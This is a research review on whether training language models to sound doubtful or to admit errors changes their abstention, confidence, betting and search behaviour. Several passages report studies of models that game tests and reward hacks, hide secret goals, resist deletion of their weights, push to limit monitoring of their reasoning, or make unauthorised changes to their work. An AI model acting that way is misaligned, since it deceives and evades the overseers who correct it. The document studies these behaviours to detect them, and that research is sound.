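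One check weakens the comparison with human beliefs. The researchers measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something", which describes no situation, and subtracted that from the reply's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Much of the original shift was therefore a general preference for certain replies, regardless of the situation. Such a preference could still affect behaviour, but it is cruder than a belief that shapes how someone interprets events.

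### Saying "I don't know" to questions the models could answer

The behaviour tests used five sets of trained models, three from separate training runs of Llama-3.1-8B and one each from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Before running each task, Wu and colleagues named the pair of beliefs they expected to affect it most. They then compared the negative version with the positive one.

To test abstention, the researchers added "I don't know" as an option to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They measured how much probability the model gave this option relative to the others. The incapable versions gave it 6.8 to 15.8 points more than the capable versions did. In Llama and Qwen, the other two pairs of beliefs made a difference of at most 3.2 points. The effect was less specific to incapability in Gemma, where the difference was 11.9 points for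 incapability and 7.4 and 6.2 for the other pairs.

The incapable versions had not lost the relevant knowledge. Without the extra option, they and the capable versions answered about equally many questions correctly, with differences of at most 2.2 points. The researchers then looked only at questions that both versions had answered correctly:

| Trained models | "I don't know", incapable | "I don't know", capable | Ratio | Difference on these questions | Difference on all questions |
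|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 | 6.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 | 7.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 | 9.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 | 16.7 points | 15.8 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 | 11.1 points | 11.9 points |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so the extra abstention was not concentrated on questions the models would have gotten wrong. The incapable versions behaved much like a model that abstains at random. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and then starts saying "I don't know" to 10 of those questions at random, on average it gives up six right answers and avoids four wrong ones, and 60% of its remaining answers are still right.

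Copying is unlikely to explain the effect on abstention. Only 4 of the 343 incapable replies contained "I don't know". Five of the worthless replies also contained it, yet training on those had a smaller effect on abstention. Only 3 of the 173 situations involved knowing something or being tested.

The figures are a limited measure of how the models act. They are average probabilities, and a model that gives "I don't know" a 10% probability would usually answer anyway. They also compare two trained versions, so some of the gap may come from capable versions abstaining less than the original model. The test didn't penalize wrong answers, so it can't show whether the models would have adjusted to higher stakes.

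Stated confidence followed a different pattern from abstention. On a scale from 1 to 9, it was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower in the incapable versions than in the capable ones. But in Llama, worthlessness lowered stated confidence about as much as incapability did, while having much less effect on abstention. In Gemma, worthlessness lowered stated confidence by 1.4 points and incapability by 0.7, but incapability had the larger effect on "I don't know" answers. The two measures came from separate tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the models did not abstain simply because they had learned to report lower confidence.

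### Stopping, giving way and other behaviour

In another test, the researchers told each model that its answers to 100 mathematics problems were wrong, then compared the probabilities of replies that stopped and replies that tried again. The incapable versions were 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely to stop than the capable versions. The worthless versions showed almost the same effect in Llama and Gemma, at 11.1 to 12.5 points. Stopping was clearly tied to incapability only in Qwen, where the difference was 9.2 points, against 1.9 for worthlessness. The models also became more likely to give up on hard problems after training on either belief.

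A model trained to speak as if it were incapable might readily accept that it was wrong but not try again, even when it could fix the error. This would make it less likely to reach the right answer.

The effects on giving way to other people were mixed:

- **Changing an answer after pushback.** In the three Llama runs, the incapable versions did this 11 to 47 points more often than the capable ones. Both other negative beliefs also had large effects. In Qwen and Gemma, incapability made almost no difference.
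- **Conforming to a user's wrong answer.** None of the three pairs of beliefs had a consistent effect.
- **Accepting an unfavourable division in a negotiation.** The incapable versions accepted less often, by 18 to 26 points. Wu and colleagues had predicted that negative beliefs would make models accept more often.

These results don't fit the idea that self-deprecating speech makes a model submissive in general. The researchers count two of the study's 17 measures as clear successes for their predictions, abstention and stating a need of one's own, such as rest or fair treatment. The worthless versions stated such needs less often than the worthy versions in all five sets.

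The training also affected some abilities. Accuracy on a separate set of factual questions changed little in Llama and Gemma, but was 4 points lower in Qwen's incapable version than in its capable version. On questions about social situations, the incapable versions scored 4 to 11 points lower across the five sets. The finding that knowledge stayed intact therefore applies to the questions in the abstention test, not to everything the models could do.

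### Steering and prompting

If a single internal change causes the different kinds of response, making that change directly should produce them without training. Wu and colleagues tried this with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. For each belief, they calculated the average difference in activity between the trained and untrained versions on the 12 questionnaire items about immediate thoughts. They added this difference to the untrained model's activity at a single layer.

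Steering moved the untrained model's choices on the other kinds of response towards the corresponding belief in seven of nine combinations of layer and strength in Llama-3.1-8B, and in five of nine in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The largest shifts were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points respectively, or about 30% to 60% of the shift that training produced. So a single direction accounts for part of the effect on the questionnaire. Other experiments steer confidence and then measure abstention, but the researchers here did not steer models during the behaviour tests, so their experiment doesn't show that the same direction makes a model say "I don't know".

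Prompting did change how the models acted. The researchers gave untrained models the belief as one sentence, a longer persona description, or that description plus examples from the training data. They tested four models on four tasks: stating a need, abstaining, stopping after being told an answer was wrong, and giving up on hard problems. By their count, at least one prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 cases. The two exceptions were Qwen3-8B on abstaining and on stopping. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the incapable and capable versions said "I don't know".

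| Model | After training | One-sentence prompt | Persona description | Persona and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

"Reproduced" overstates the result for Llama, where every prompt had a smaller effect than training. But on hard problems, prompts often had the larger effect. In Gemma, a one-sentence prompt raised the rate of giving up by 33.9 points, while training raised it by 10.0.

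Wu and colleagues conclude that the change in behaviour follows from the belief, whether the belief comes from training or from a prompt. Role-play would also explain the results. A model told to play an incapable person can infer that such a person gives up easily, and the training examples may have taught the model to play that character without being told to. The researchers use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses, so they don't rule out role-play. Under either explanation, training the model on a character's speech also changed how it acted.

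### Incapability is not humility

A model with calibrated humility would express doubt mainly about its wrong answers. The incapable versions were instead trained to imitate a speaker who doubts themselves whatever the task. They abstained more often on questions they could answer, as one would expect from general self-doubt. This result doesn't show that a model trained to say "I'm not sure about this date" would start to withhold dates it knows.

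In the HypoTermInstruct experiments, learning to admit ignorance of invented terms did not make models less willing to answer questions about real ones. This suggests that training a model to admit ignorance selectively might not make it abstain from questions it can answer. But the HypoTermInstruct experiments and Wu and colleagues' study used different models, data and tests, and Wu and colleagues did not train a version on selective admissions. A direct comparison would train one version of a model on selective admissions and another on sweeping ones, then give both the same abstention test.

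Their training data were also unusually uniform, with every reply in a set written from the same belief. When the researchers replaced some replies with neutral ones or ones written from other beliefs, the effect on questionnaire answers became less specific to the target belief. Companies train assistants on a mixture of confident, neutral and doubtful text, so a modest amount of self-deprecation in that mixture might have a weaker effect.

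The main abstention results come from three models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than current leading assistants. Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or responses to contrary evidence, so it is unclear whether a model trained to speak as if it were incapable would correct a real mistake more readily when shown proof, or would instead give up.

### Other self-descriptions that changed choices

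Two studies that were not about doubt also found that training a model to describe itself changed its choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. They trained separate versions to identify as the weights, the running process, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. They filtered out any text that expressed a wish, intention or value judgement.

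They then presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of these things. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Across all the scenarios, 72 of 75 comparisons moved in the predicted direction. Most versions became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with, so resistance did not rise generally. When an identical copy would survive elsewhere, the models trained to identify with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. A learned manner of speaking would not explain these choices, which follow from the content of the statements.

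*Consciousness Cluster* (2026) shows a weaker link between words and acts. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 600 examples to say that it was conscious and had feelings. It then expressed preferences that were absent from the examples, such as discomfort with people monitoring its reasoning. When asked to contribute to a proposal about this monitoring, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. But it acted on its new preferences only when a prompt invited it to, and it still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with them. Most of the tests measured the model's stated preferences.

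### Self-reports that fail to predict behaviour

A larger body of work suggests the opposite. *The Personality Illusion*, which Wu and colleagues cite, gave personality questionnaires to 12 models and compared the answers with the models' behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

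Poor questionnaires could explain the gap between self-reports and behaviour, since broad personality traits predict specific acts only weakly even in people. Two studies, each covering 25 models, addressed this problem. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built scenarios directly from the statements that the models had rated, but the ratings still predicted behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire based on how language models behave. On one trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings of the same text. Using AI judges alone would have made the self-reports look fairly accurate.

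*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that more specific questions helped predict models' behaviour, but mostly within a single conversation. For sycophancy, the correlation between what models said they would do and what they did was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. The models' self-reports stayed fairly consistent, but their behaviour depended on whether they could still see the earlier statement. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. But the honesty task measured the confidence figures that models gave for their answers, so this correlation is between two kinds of statement.

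*Strangers to Themselves* offers a reason for the gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. Across nine evaluations, models' descriptions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with how they behaved. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.16. Their self-descriptions seem to come from a general picture of AI assistants, with a bias towards good behaviour.

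These correlations don't contradict the results of Wu and colleagues, because they concern a different question. If most assistants have learned the same favourable self-description, it doesn't show which ones behave well, but replacing it through training could still change how a model acts. The correlations do mean that a model's new self-description can't be used as evidence that its behaviour has changed too.

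The persona experiments are harder to reconcile, because prompts in *The Personality Illusion* changed self-descriptions but had little effect on behaviour, while Wu and colleagues found that prompts affected behaviour in most cases. Wu and colleagues made a stronger comparison, between opposite beliefs, whereas the earlier experiment compared a persona with the model's default. The tasks also differed in how closely they matched the trait being tested. Giving up is close to what "incapable" means, while agreeableness is less closely related to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. The results largely agree on the most similar tasks. The earlier experiment found little effect on sycophancy, and training models to sound incapable did not consistently make them adopt a user's wrong answer.

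## Training models to admit their errors

Wu and colleagues trained models on sweeping self-doubt. Other researchers have trained models to make specific, truthful admissions, such as that an answer was wrong or that a reply broke an instruction. In most experiments so far, this training improved the models' admissions without reducing their errors or misbehavior.

### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a school-level factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model truthfully says yes or no. Each of the 385 questions appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The training covered both the model's first answer and its reply to the user's follow-up, so the model learned to make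 errors as well as to admit them.

The researchers then tested the model on four long tasks that had nothing to do with factual questions. The instructions gave it a second, undesirable goal and told it to keep that goal secret. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden goal, and they asked the same in control runs where it had none. They scored the replies with the F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

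F1 combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, and recall, the share of cases with a hidden goal in which the model admits it. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, so its F1 was 0. After training, F1 was 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of control trials. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

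The trained model still completed the goals in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, with no significant change from before training. Each rate comes from only 20 runs, so rates near 50% have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate change. The F1 score also counts an admission as correct if the goal was in the instructions, whether or not the model achieved it, so it is closer to a measure of whether the model discloses its instructions than of whether it confesses what it did.

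The model's answers were less candid when the researchers asked about harm instead of hidden goals, with an F1 of 0.32 for one wording and 0.55 for another. Some of the goals were not obviously harmful, which explains part of the drop.

### Honesty or disobedience?

The trained model might have revealed its goals because it had become less obedient to its developer. In a separate test where the developer's instructions conflicted with a user's request, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Asking the model about a goal that the developer wants kept secret creates the same kind of conflict.

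Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was not the main cause, and two of their other experiments support this view. In one, they reversed 10% of the admissions in the training data, so that the model sometimes called a right answer false or a wrong one true. The model practised as many wrong answers as before, but it revealed less about its hidden goals. In the other, they used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training the model to admit errors according to the facts had little effect on its later honesty. Training it to admit errors according to what it apparently believed improved its honesty much more, even though many of those "admissions" were false.

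The model therefore seems to have learned to report its beliefs. This is useful when a model has detected that it did something wrong, but a model that reports its beliefs perfectly will still report an undetected mistake as correct.

### Admitting mistakes without making fewer

Self-report fine-tuning reduced factual accuracy. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li gave the trained model questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, and it got 43% of them wrong. This is unsurprising, since half of its training examples showed it giving a wrong answer.

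The researchers tried to fix this by training on mistakes GPT-4.1 had made on its own. This model got 11% of the questions wrong, compared with 48% for a matched version trained on wrong answers the model would never have given. They report the model's error rate before this training as 9% in one place and near zero in another. By either figure, learning to admit its own mistakes did not make the model more accurate.

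The version trained on its own mistakes was also much less likely to reveal a hidden goal. When the researchers told the models to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, the version trained on supplied errors still confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as with no training.

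But when shown wrong answers to new questions, of a kind the model actually gives, the version trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of them, compared with 27% for the other version. For an ordinary assistant, this may matter more than disclosing secret goals. The training that produced the most impressive honesty in unusual situations was worse at getting the model to reject its typical errors. All these results come from one model, mostly with a single training run per version. Chaurasia and colleagues could not establish why the two kinds of error had different effects.

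### Confessions

OpenAI has tried using reinforcement learning to train a model to write a separate confession after it answers, listing what a good answer should have done and whether its answer did it. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep whatever it gained by cheating.

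They give the example of a programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by gaming the tests, so gaming has the higher expected reward. The model then chooses separately whether to confess. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the truth has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. This condition should usually hold, because a model that knows how it cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one stated fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

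Suppose the judge accepts honest confessions 80% of the time, and that passing the tests and convincing the judge each earn 1 point. The table shows the average reward for three policies, first under OpenAI's scheme and then under an alternative in which a model that admits cheating loses its points for the task.

| Policy | Admission keeps the task reward | Admission forfeits the task reward |
|---|---|---|
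| Try to solve the task, report truthfully | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Game the tests, admit it | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Game the tests, deny it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under OpenAI's scheme, a model earns the most reward by cheating and admitting it. Punishing admitted cheating wouldn't make honest work the best policy in this example, because cheating and denying it would then earn more reward. Keeping the rewards separate protects honesty in the confession but leaves the incentive to cheat unchanged.

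In one experiment, researchers asked a model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, even when the sentence had a different number of words. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures to meet the word counts.

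Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on several tests unlike the training tasks. After training, the model was more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, and less likely to say it was unsure, while its confessions changed little when it had behaved well. The trend reversed on one test of deliberately poor performance, where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why. The researchers sorted confessions by whether the model had misbehaved, so the comparison doesn't show whether misbehaviour became rarer. They describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

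They also found that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction through confusion than to breaking one on purpose. This limits how much confessions can help with ordinary mistakes, since users most need a warning when the model is confused.

### Did the training improve honesty?

Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has argued that self-report training can make models more honest in new situations, but only if the training includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. His main evidence is his own group's work, in which such training raised the average rate of honest replies across five unfamiliar tests from 27% to 52%. Three of the tests used models that the researchers had explicitly trained to lie.

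The experiments with GPT-4.1 fit this account. Before any training, the model almost always admitted an error when a researcher inserted a wrong answer as if the model had written it and then asked about it. Training the model only on the admissions, and not on the errors, therefore corrected little, and most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared.

Marks is less convinced that confession training improved honesty. The OpenAI model already confessed well without it, and the team found no cases of deliberate omission before or after training. He suspects that the model became more thorough, which is useful but different from becoming less willing to deceive. He also doubts that a separate channel for honest reports has proved useful yet. His group tried several ways of creating one, and none worked better than training the assistant to be honest in its normal replies.

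Barak accepts that blatant lies in confessions were rare to begin with, but is more optimistic about the separate channel. Barak and Marks disagree partly because the team did not repeat the word-count experiment without the confession reward. Barak would expect the accuracy of confessions to have stayed flat in that case, while Marks thinks it might have risen anyway. Marks's caution seems right on the present evidence, though it concerns why the admissions improved. Neither researcher claims that the training improved the underlying answers.

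### Do separate rewards explain the split?

Separate rewards can explain why confession training leaves a motive to cheat, but they can't be the whole explanation, because self-report fine-tuning used no rewards and produced a similar split. In both methods, nothing in the training favoured better answers. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, found that training agents to report misbehaviour did little to change how often they misbehaved, whereas using the same data to train against the misbehaviour itself reduced it.

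Putting honesty and task success into a single reward makes conduct respond, though not always for the better. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether short programs contained a bug. Calling a program correct always earned b points, because the reward did not check that verdict. Calling it buggy earned r points, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If p is the model's chance of finding such an input in a buggy program, reporting the bug pays more on average than bluffing when

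pr > b

With p = 0.7 and b = 1, for example, r must exceed about 1.43. The full analysis also accounts for the programs that really are correct, which push the model towards bluffing early in training. Across seven experimental conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above the simple threshold ended in persistent bluffing. Most runs below it did, although some models avoided it by getting better at the honest task in time. But the reward for honesty can also be too high. At about three times the threshold, two models called roughly half of the correct programs buggy.

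In the mathematics condition, the model received a fixed reward for answering "I don't know". The same rule predicts when a model will stop attempting problems it could often solve because that reward is too large. Rewarding admissions of ignorance too highly can therefore harm a model's conduct as much as rewarding bluffs too highly.

There is also a case in which training only a model's judgements about its answers did change how it worked. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded small models only for saying correctly whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were right. They compared these with models rewarded for solving the problems, on six sets of test questions:

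| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Average length, trained to solve | Average length, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 tokens | 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 tokens | 1,936 tokens |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 tokens | 1,152 tokens |

The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with shorter reasoning. When the researchers planted mistakes in a partly finished solution, a model trained to judge was much better at recovering than the original model or one trained to solve. The gains in accuracy may be small in absolute terms. For the smallest model, a majority vote over several attempts at one set of problems was right 52.2% of the time before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

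Learning to check solutions probably differs from learning to confess because it requires mathematical reasoning, which a model can also use while it is still solving the problem. Admitting a fault it already knows about takes no new skill. This fits the shared-estimate hypothesis, since of the two, only learning to check solutions would improve the estimate.

### What admission is worth on its own

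Admissions can help the people who use or oversee a model even if the model's conduct stays the same. Some researchers deliberately train models to make admissions without changing their conduct. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to review a model's answers honestly. The adapter is switched off while the model answers and on afterwards, so training it can't affect the answers. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and never admit it. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the good ones. An ordinary model reading the same responses flagged 46.1% of the bad ones. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly trained one adapter that makes many fine-tuned models describe what their training taught them.

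Li and colleagues' method can work this way too. When they used the trained GPT-4.1 only to answer questions about runs by the original model, F1 for hidden goals was still 0.90. Developers could audit with the trained model and give users the original, which gets fewer facts wrong.

False alarms limit how much anyone can rely on admissions. If 10 of every 1,000 responses are bad, a reviewer with the error rates that Dietz and colleagues report would flag about 10 bad responses and 47 good ones, so only about one in six flags would be correct. Someone must then check the flags and act on them. Developers might use true admissions to find and fix the faulty tests that rewarded cheating before training the next model, which would indirectly improve its behavior.

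An admission helps least when the damage can't be undone. In case studies from Anthropic, several models made unauthorised changes to their assigned work and disclosed them. Disclosure lets someone reverse such changes, but it can't restore a deleted file that has no backup. To prevent that kind of harm, the model would have to recognise the problem before acting and then stop, but agents sometimes acknowledge evidence against their plan and continue anyway.

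## Comparing what models say with how they bet, search and abstain

Several research groups have compared existing models' confidence with their choices, without training them. They measure how confident a model is, then give it a decision in which that confidence should matter, such as a bet. These comparisons can't show what training would change. But if a model's choices hardly follow its stated confidence, correcting the stated confidence is unlikely to correct the choices.

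### Three ways of measuring confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They measured confidence in three ways because researchers don't agree on which is best.

One method uses output probabilities. Before writing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers asked the model to reply "T" if its answer was true and "F" if it was not, then calculated

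confidence = P(T) / [P(T) + P(F)]

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is its stated confidence, the probability it gives when asked. For repeated sampling, the model answered the same question 100 times, and its confidence was the share of replies that agreed with its main answer.

These measures often give different results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by their output probabilities on the same questions.

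The largest comparison, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, which means that one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

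Part of the reason is that the ratings bunch together. If a model rates almost every answer at 9, its ratings can't reflect differences between questions. Training models to follow instructions didn't clearly help. The correlation was 0.172 in instruction-tuned models and 0.118 in the versions without that training, a difference that could be due to chance. The calibration error of the ratings was higher in the instruction-tuned models, at 0.287 against 0.191. Irrelevant remarks before the question, whether praise, criticism or nonsense, also raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the output probabilities.

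The ratings still carried some information. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, weighting 16 votes by their ratings raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%. Output probabilities are also an imperfect standard because they are often miscalibrated. The study didn't test how the models act, but its results mean that whether a model seems to act on its confidence can depend on how that confidence is measured.

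### Betting against a forecast

Pal and colleagues tested five models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and two from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

The researchers first checked that the models understood betting. They offered a market on a fair coin toss in which the price implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads, and gave each model $100 to bet. In some trials the goal was to maximise expected money, which means staking everything on the favourable side. In others it was to maximise the expected logarithm of money, which makes large losses count for more. The best stake is then a fraction of the money available:

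stake = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Here p is the bettor's probability for the outcome and m is the probability implied by the price, with p greater than m. Six of the seven models chose the favourable side every time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every stake right. The seventh, Gemma, chose the wrong side in two of four cases. One example in the prompt wrongly suggested a stake of $13.30 where the formula gives $40, but this should have affected the size of the bets more than their direction.

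The main test used 366 forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The questions opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its confidence without seeing the market's probability. In a separate conversation, it saw that probability and was instructed to form its own estimate and bet accordingly.

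Suppose a model with $100 to bet gives an event a 70% chance, while the market price implies 50%. Each dollar staked on "yes" wins or loses a dollar, so it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40 on average. Under the logarithmic goal, the best stake is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 40% of the money, or $40, for an average gain of $16. If the model stakes $40 on "no" instead, its own forecast implies an average loss of $16. That bet would be right for someone who gave the event a 30% chance, so the model's revealed confidence is 30%, although its stated confidence is 70%.

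No model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast more than 79% of the time, under either goal or with either measure of confidence. In many of these comparisons, the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. The researchers also measured how far each bet was from the best bet given the model's forecast. If the best bet is $40 on "yes", a $40 bet on "no" is $80 away and not betting is $40 away. Under the logarithmic goal, most models were further from the best bet on average than if they had never bet.

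### Did the models defer to the market?

The market price could explain some of this. At least 100 people had forecast each question, so a model might reasonably treat the price as evidence and revise its estimate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models make predictions close to the market's when their prompts include market data.

However, moving towards the price shouldn't by itself change the side of the bet. A model that moves its forecast halfway from 70% to a price of 50% ends up at 60%, which still favours "yes". If it moves all the way, it has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt required a bet. An arbitrary choice would match the original forecast about half the time. This could explain much of the inconsistency, but not why some models bet against their forecasts most of the time.

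A reluctance to give extreme probabilities might change how a model bets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, several models gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that were almost certain according to market prices. A model that gives 97% on its own might give 90% after seeing a price of 95%, which would lead it to bet on "no".

Another problem is that the bets and the probability estimates came from separate conversations. The betting prompt let a model reason before it bet, while the output-probability method asked for a single letter, so the bet may have followed a different forecast. The choices were not random, since the sides a model chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 90%. A better test would compare each bet with the estimate the model made just before it in the same conversation.

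Some evidence suggests that reasoning brings a model's actions closer to its beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs about the maze from its internal activity and inferred what it valued from its moves. The estimated loss from acting against its beliefs fell from 0.47 when it had to move immediately to 0.27 after it had reasoned. These figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted fewer than half of the model's moves in new positions. In three examples, though, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to go through it.

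*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models on 104 football matches. The results suggest that newer models also differ sharply in betting discipline, even when they make similar forecasts.

### Searching when unsure

Searching lets a model act on doubt without abstaining. Pal and colleagues asked the models 400 trivia questions and measured their confidence. They then asked the same questions in new conversations, where the model could call a search tool instead of answering. In the prompt, they described the tool as reliable and told the model to use it only if unsure.

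The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation between each group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. This avoided setting a threshold for "unsure", which different models might reasonably place differently. A correlation of 1 means that the model searched less with every step up in confidence. Most correlations were positive but well below 1. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's output probabilities had almost no relationship with how often they searched.

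The score can make sensible behaviour look inconsistent. Suppose a model always searches for the tenth of questions it is least confident about and never searches for the rest. This rule is consistent, but the correlation is only 0.52 because nine of the ten confidence groups have the same search rate. If the model instead searched for the half it is less confident about, the correlation would be 0.87. A moderate score could therefore come from a model that uses its confidence well but rarely searches, although scores near zero are harder to explain this way.

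*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also found that models search at the wrong times. It compared tool use with how often models could answer each question unaided, and found no consistent relationship. Models often called tools for questions they got right unaided more than 90% of the time. Some, including Qwen3-8B, often failed to call them for questions they got right less than 20% of the time. The study measured what the models knew rather than how confident they were, so the models may still have been acting on mistaken beliefs about what they knew.

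*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports another form of overuse, in which models asked for help even though doing so was certain to lower their score.

The wording of a question can also trigger a search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models with their vendors' own search tools. Some questions concerned news from November 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the right choice was to search. The researchers found that part of the models' apparent self-knowledge was sensitivity to wording. A model that searches whenever a question seems to be about recent events will often be right to search, even if it has no estimate of how likely it is to answer correctly.

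### Keeping or dropping an answer under challenge

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models defended their confident answers and reconsidered their doubtful ones. After each answer, they told the model that it was wrong, without giving evidence, and recorded whether it changed its answer. They used four sets of questions on code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The score works like the one for searching, so 1 means the model kept its answer more often with every step up in confidence.

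| Model | Score using output probabilities | Score using repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The GPT models, which did badly at betting, were the most consistent here. All the models sometimes dropped confident answers and kept doubtful ones, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On the general-knowledge questions, Llama scored −0.89 when they used output probabilities, which suggests that it gave up its most confident answers most readily. It scored 0.64 when they used repeated sampling, which suggests that it tended to keep its confident answers and give up its doubtful ones.

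One variation comes close to testing whether expressing doubt changes behaviour. The researchers told the three open-weight models to end each initial answer with a confidence percentage. Consistency under challenge rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used output probabilities.

Stating a confidence figure may not have caused even the larger gain. Most of that gain came from the science questions, where other instructions sometimes worked just as well. Gemma's score on those questions rose by 0.85 when it had to state its confidence and by 0.86 when it only had to answer briefly.

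### Does better calibration make choices more consistent?

If the models' main problem were inaccurate confidence, the better-calibrated ones should act more consistently with their confidence. Pal and colleagues ranked the models by calibration, task performance and this consistency. Averaged over eight combinations of experiment and confidence measure, consistency had a rank correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance.

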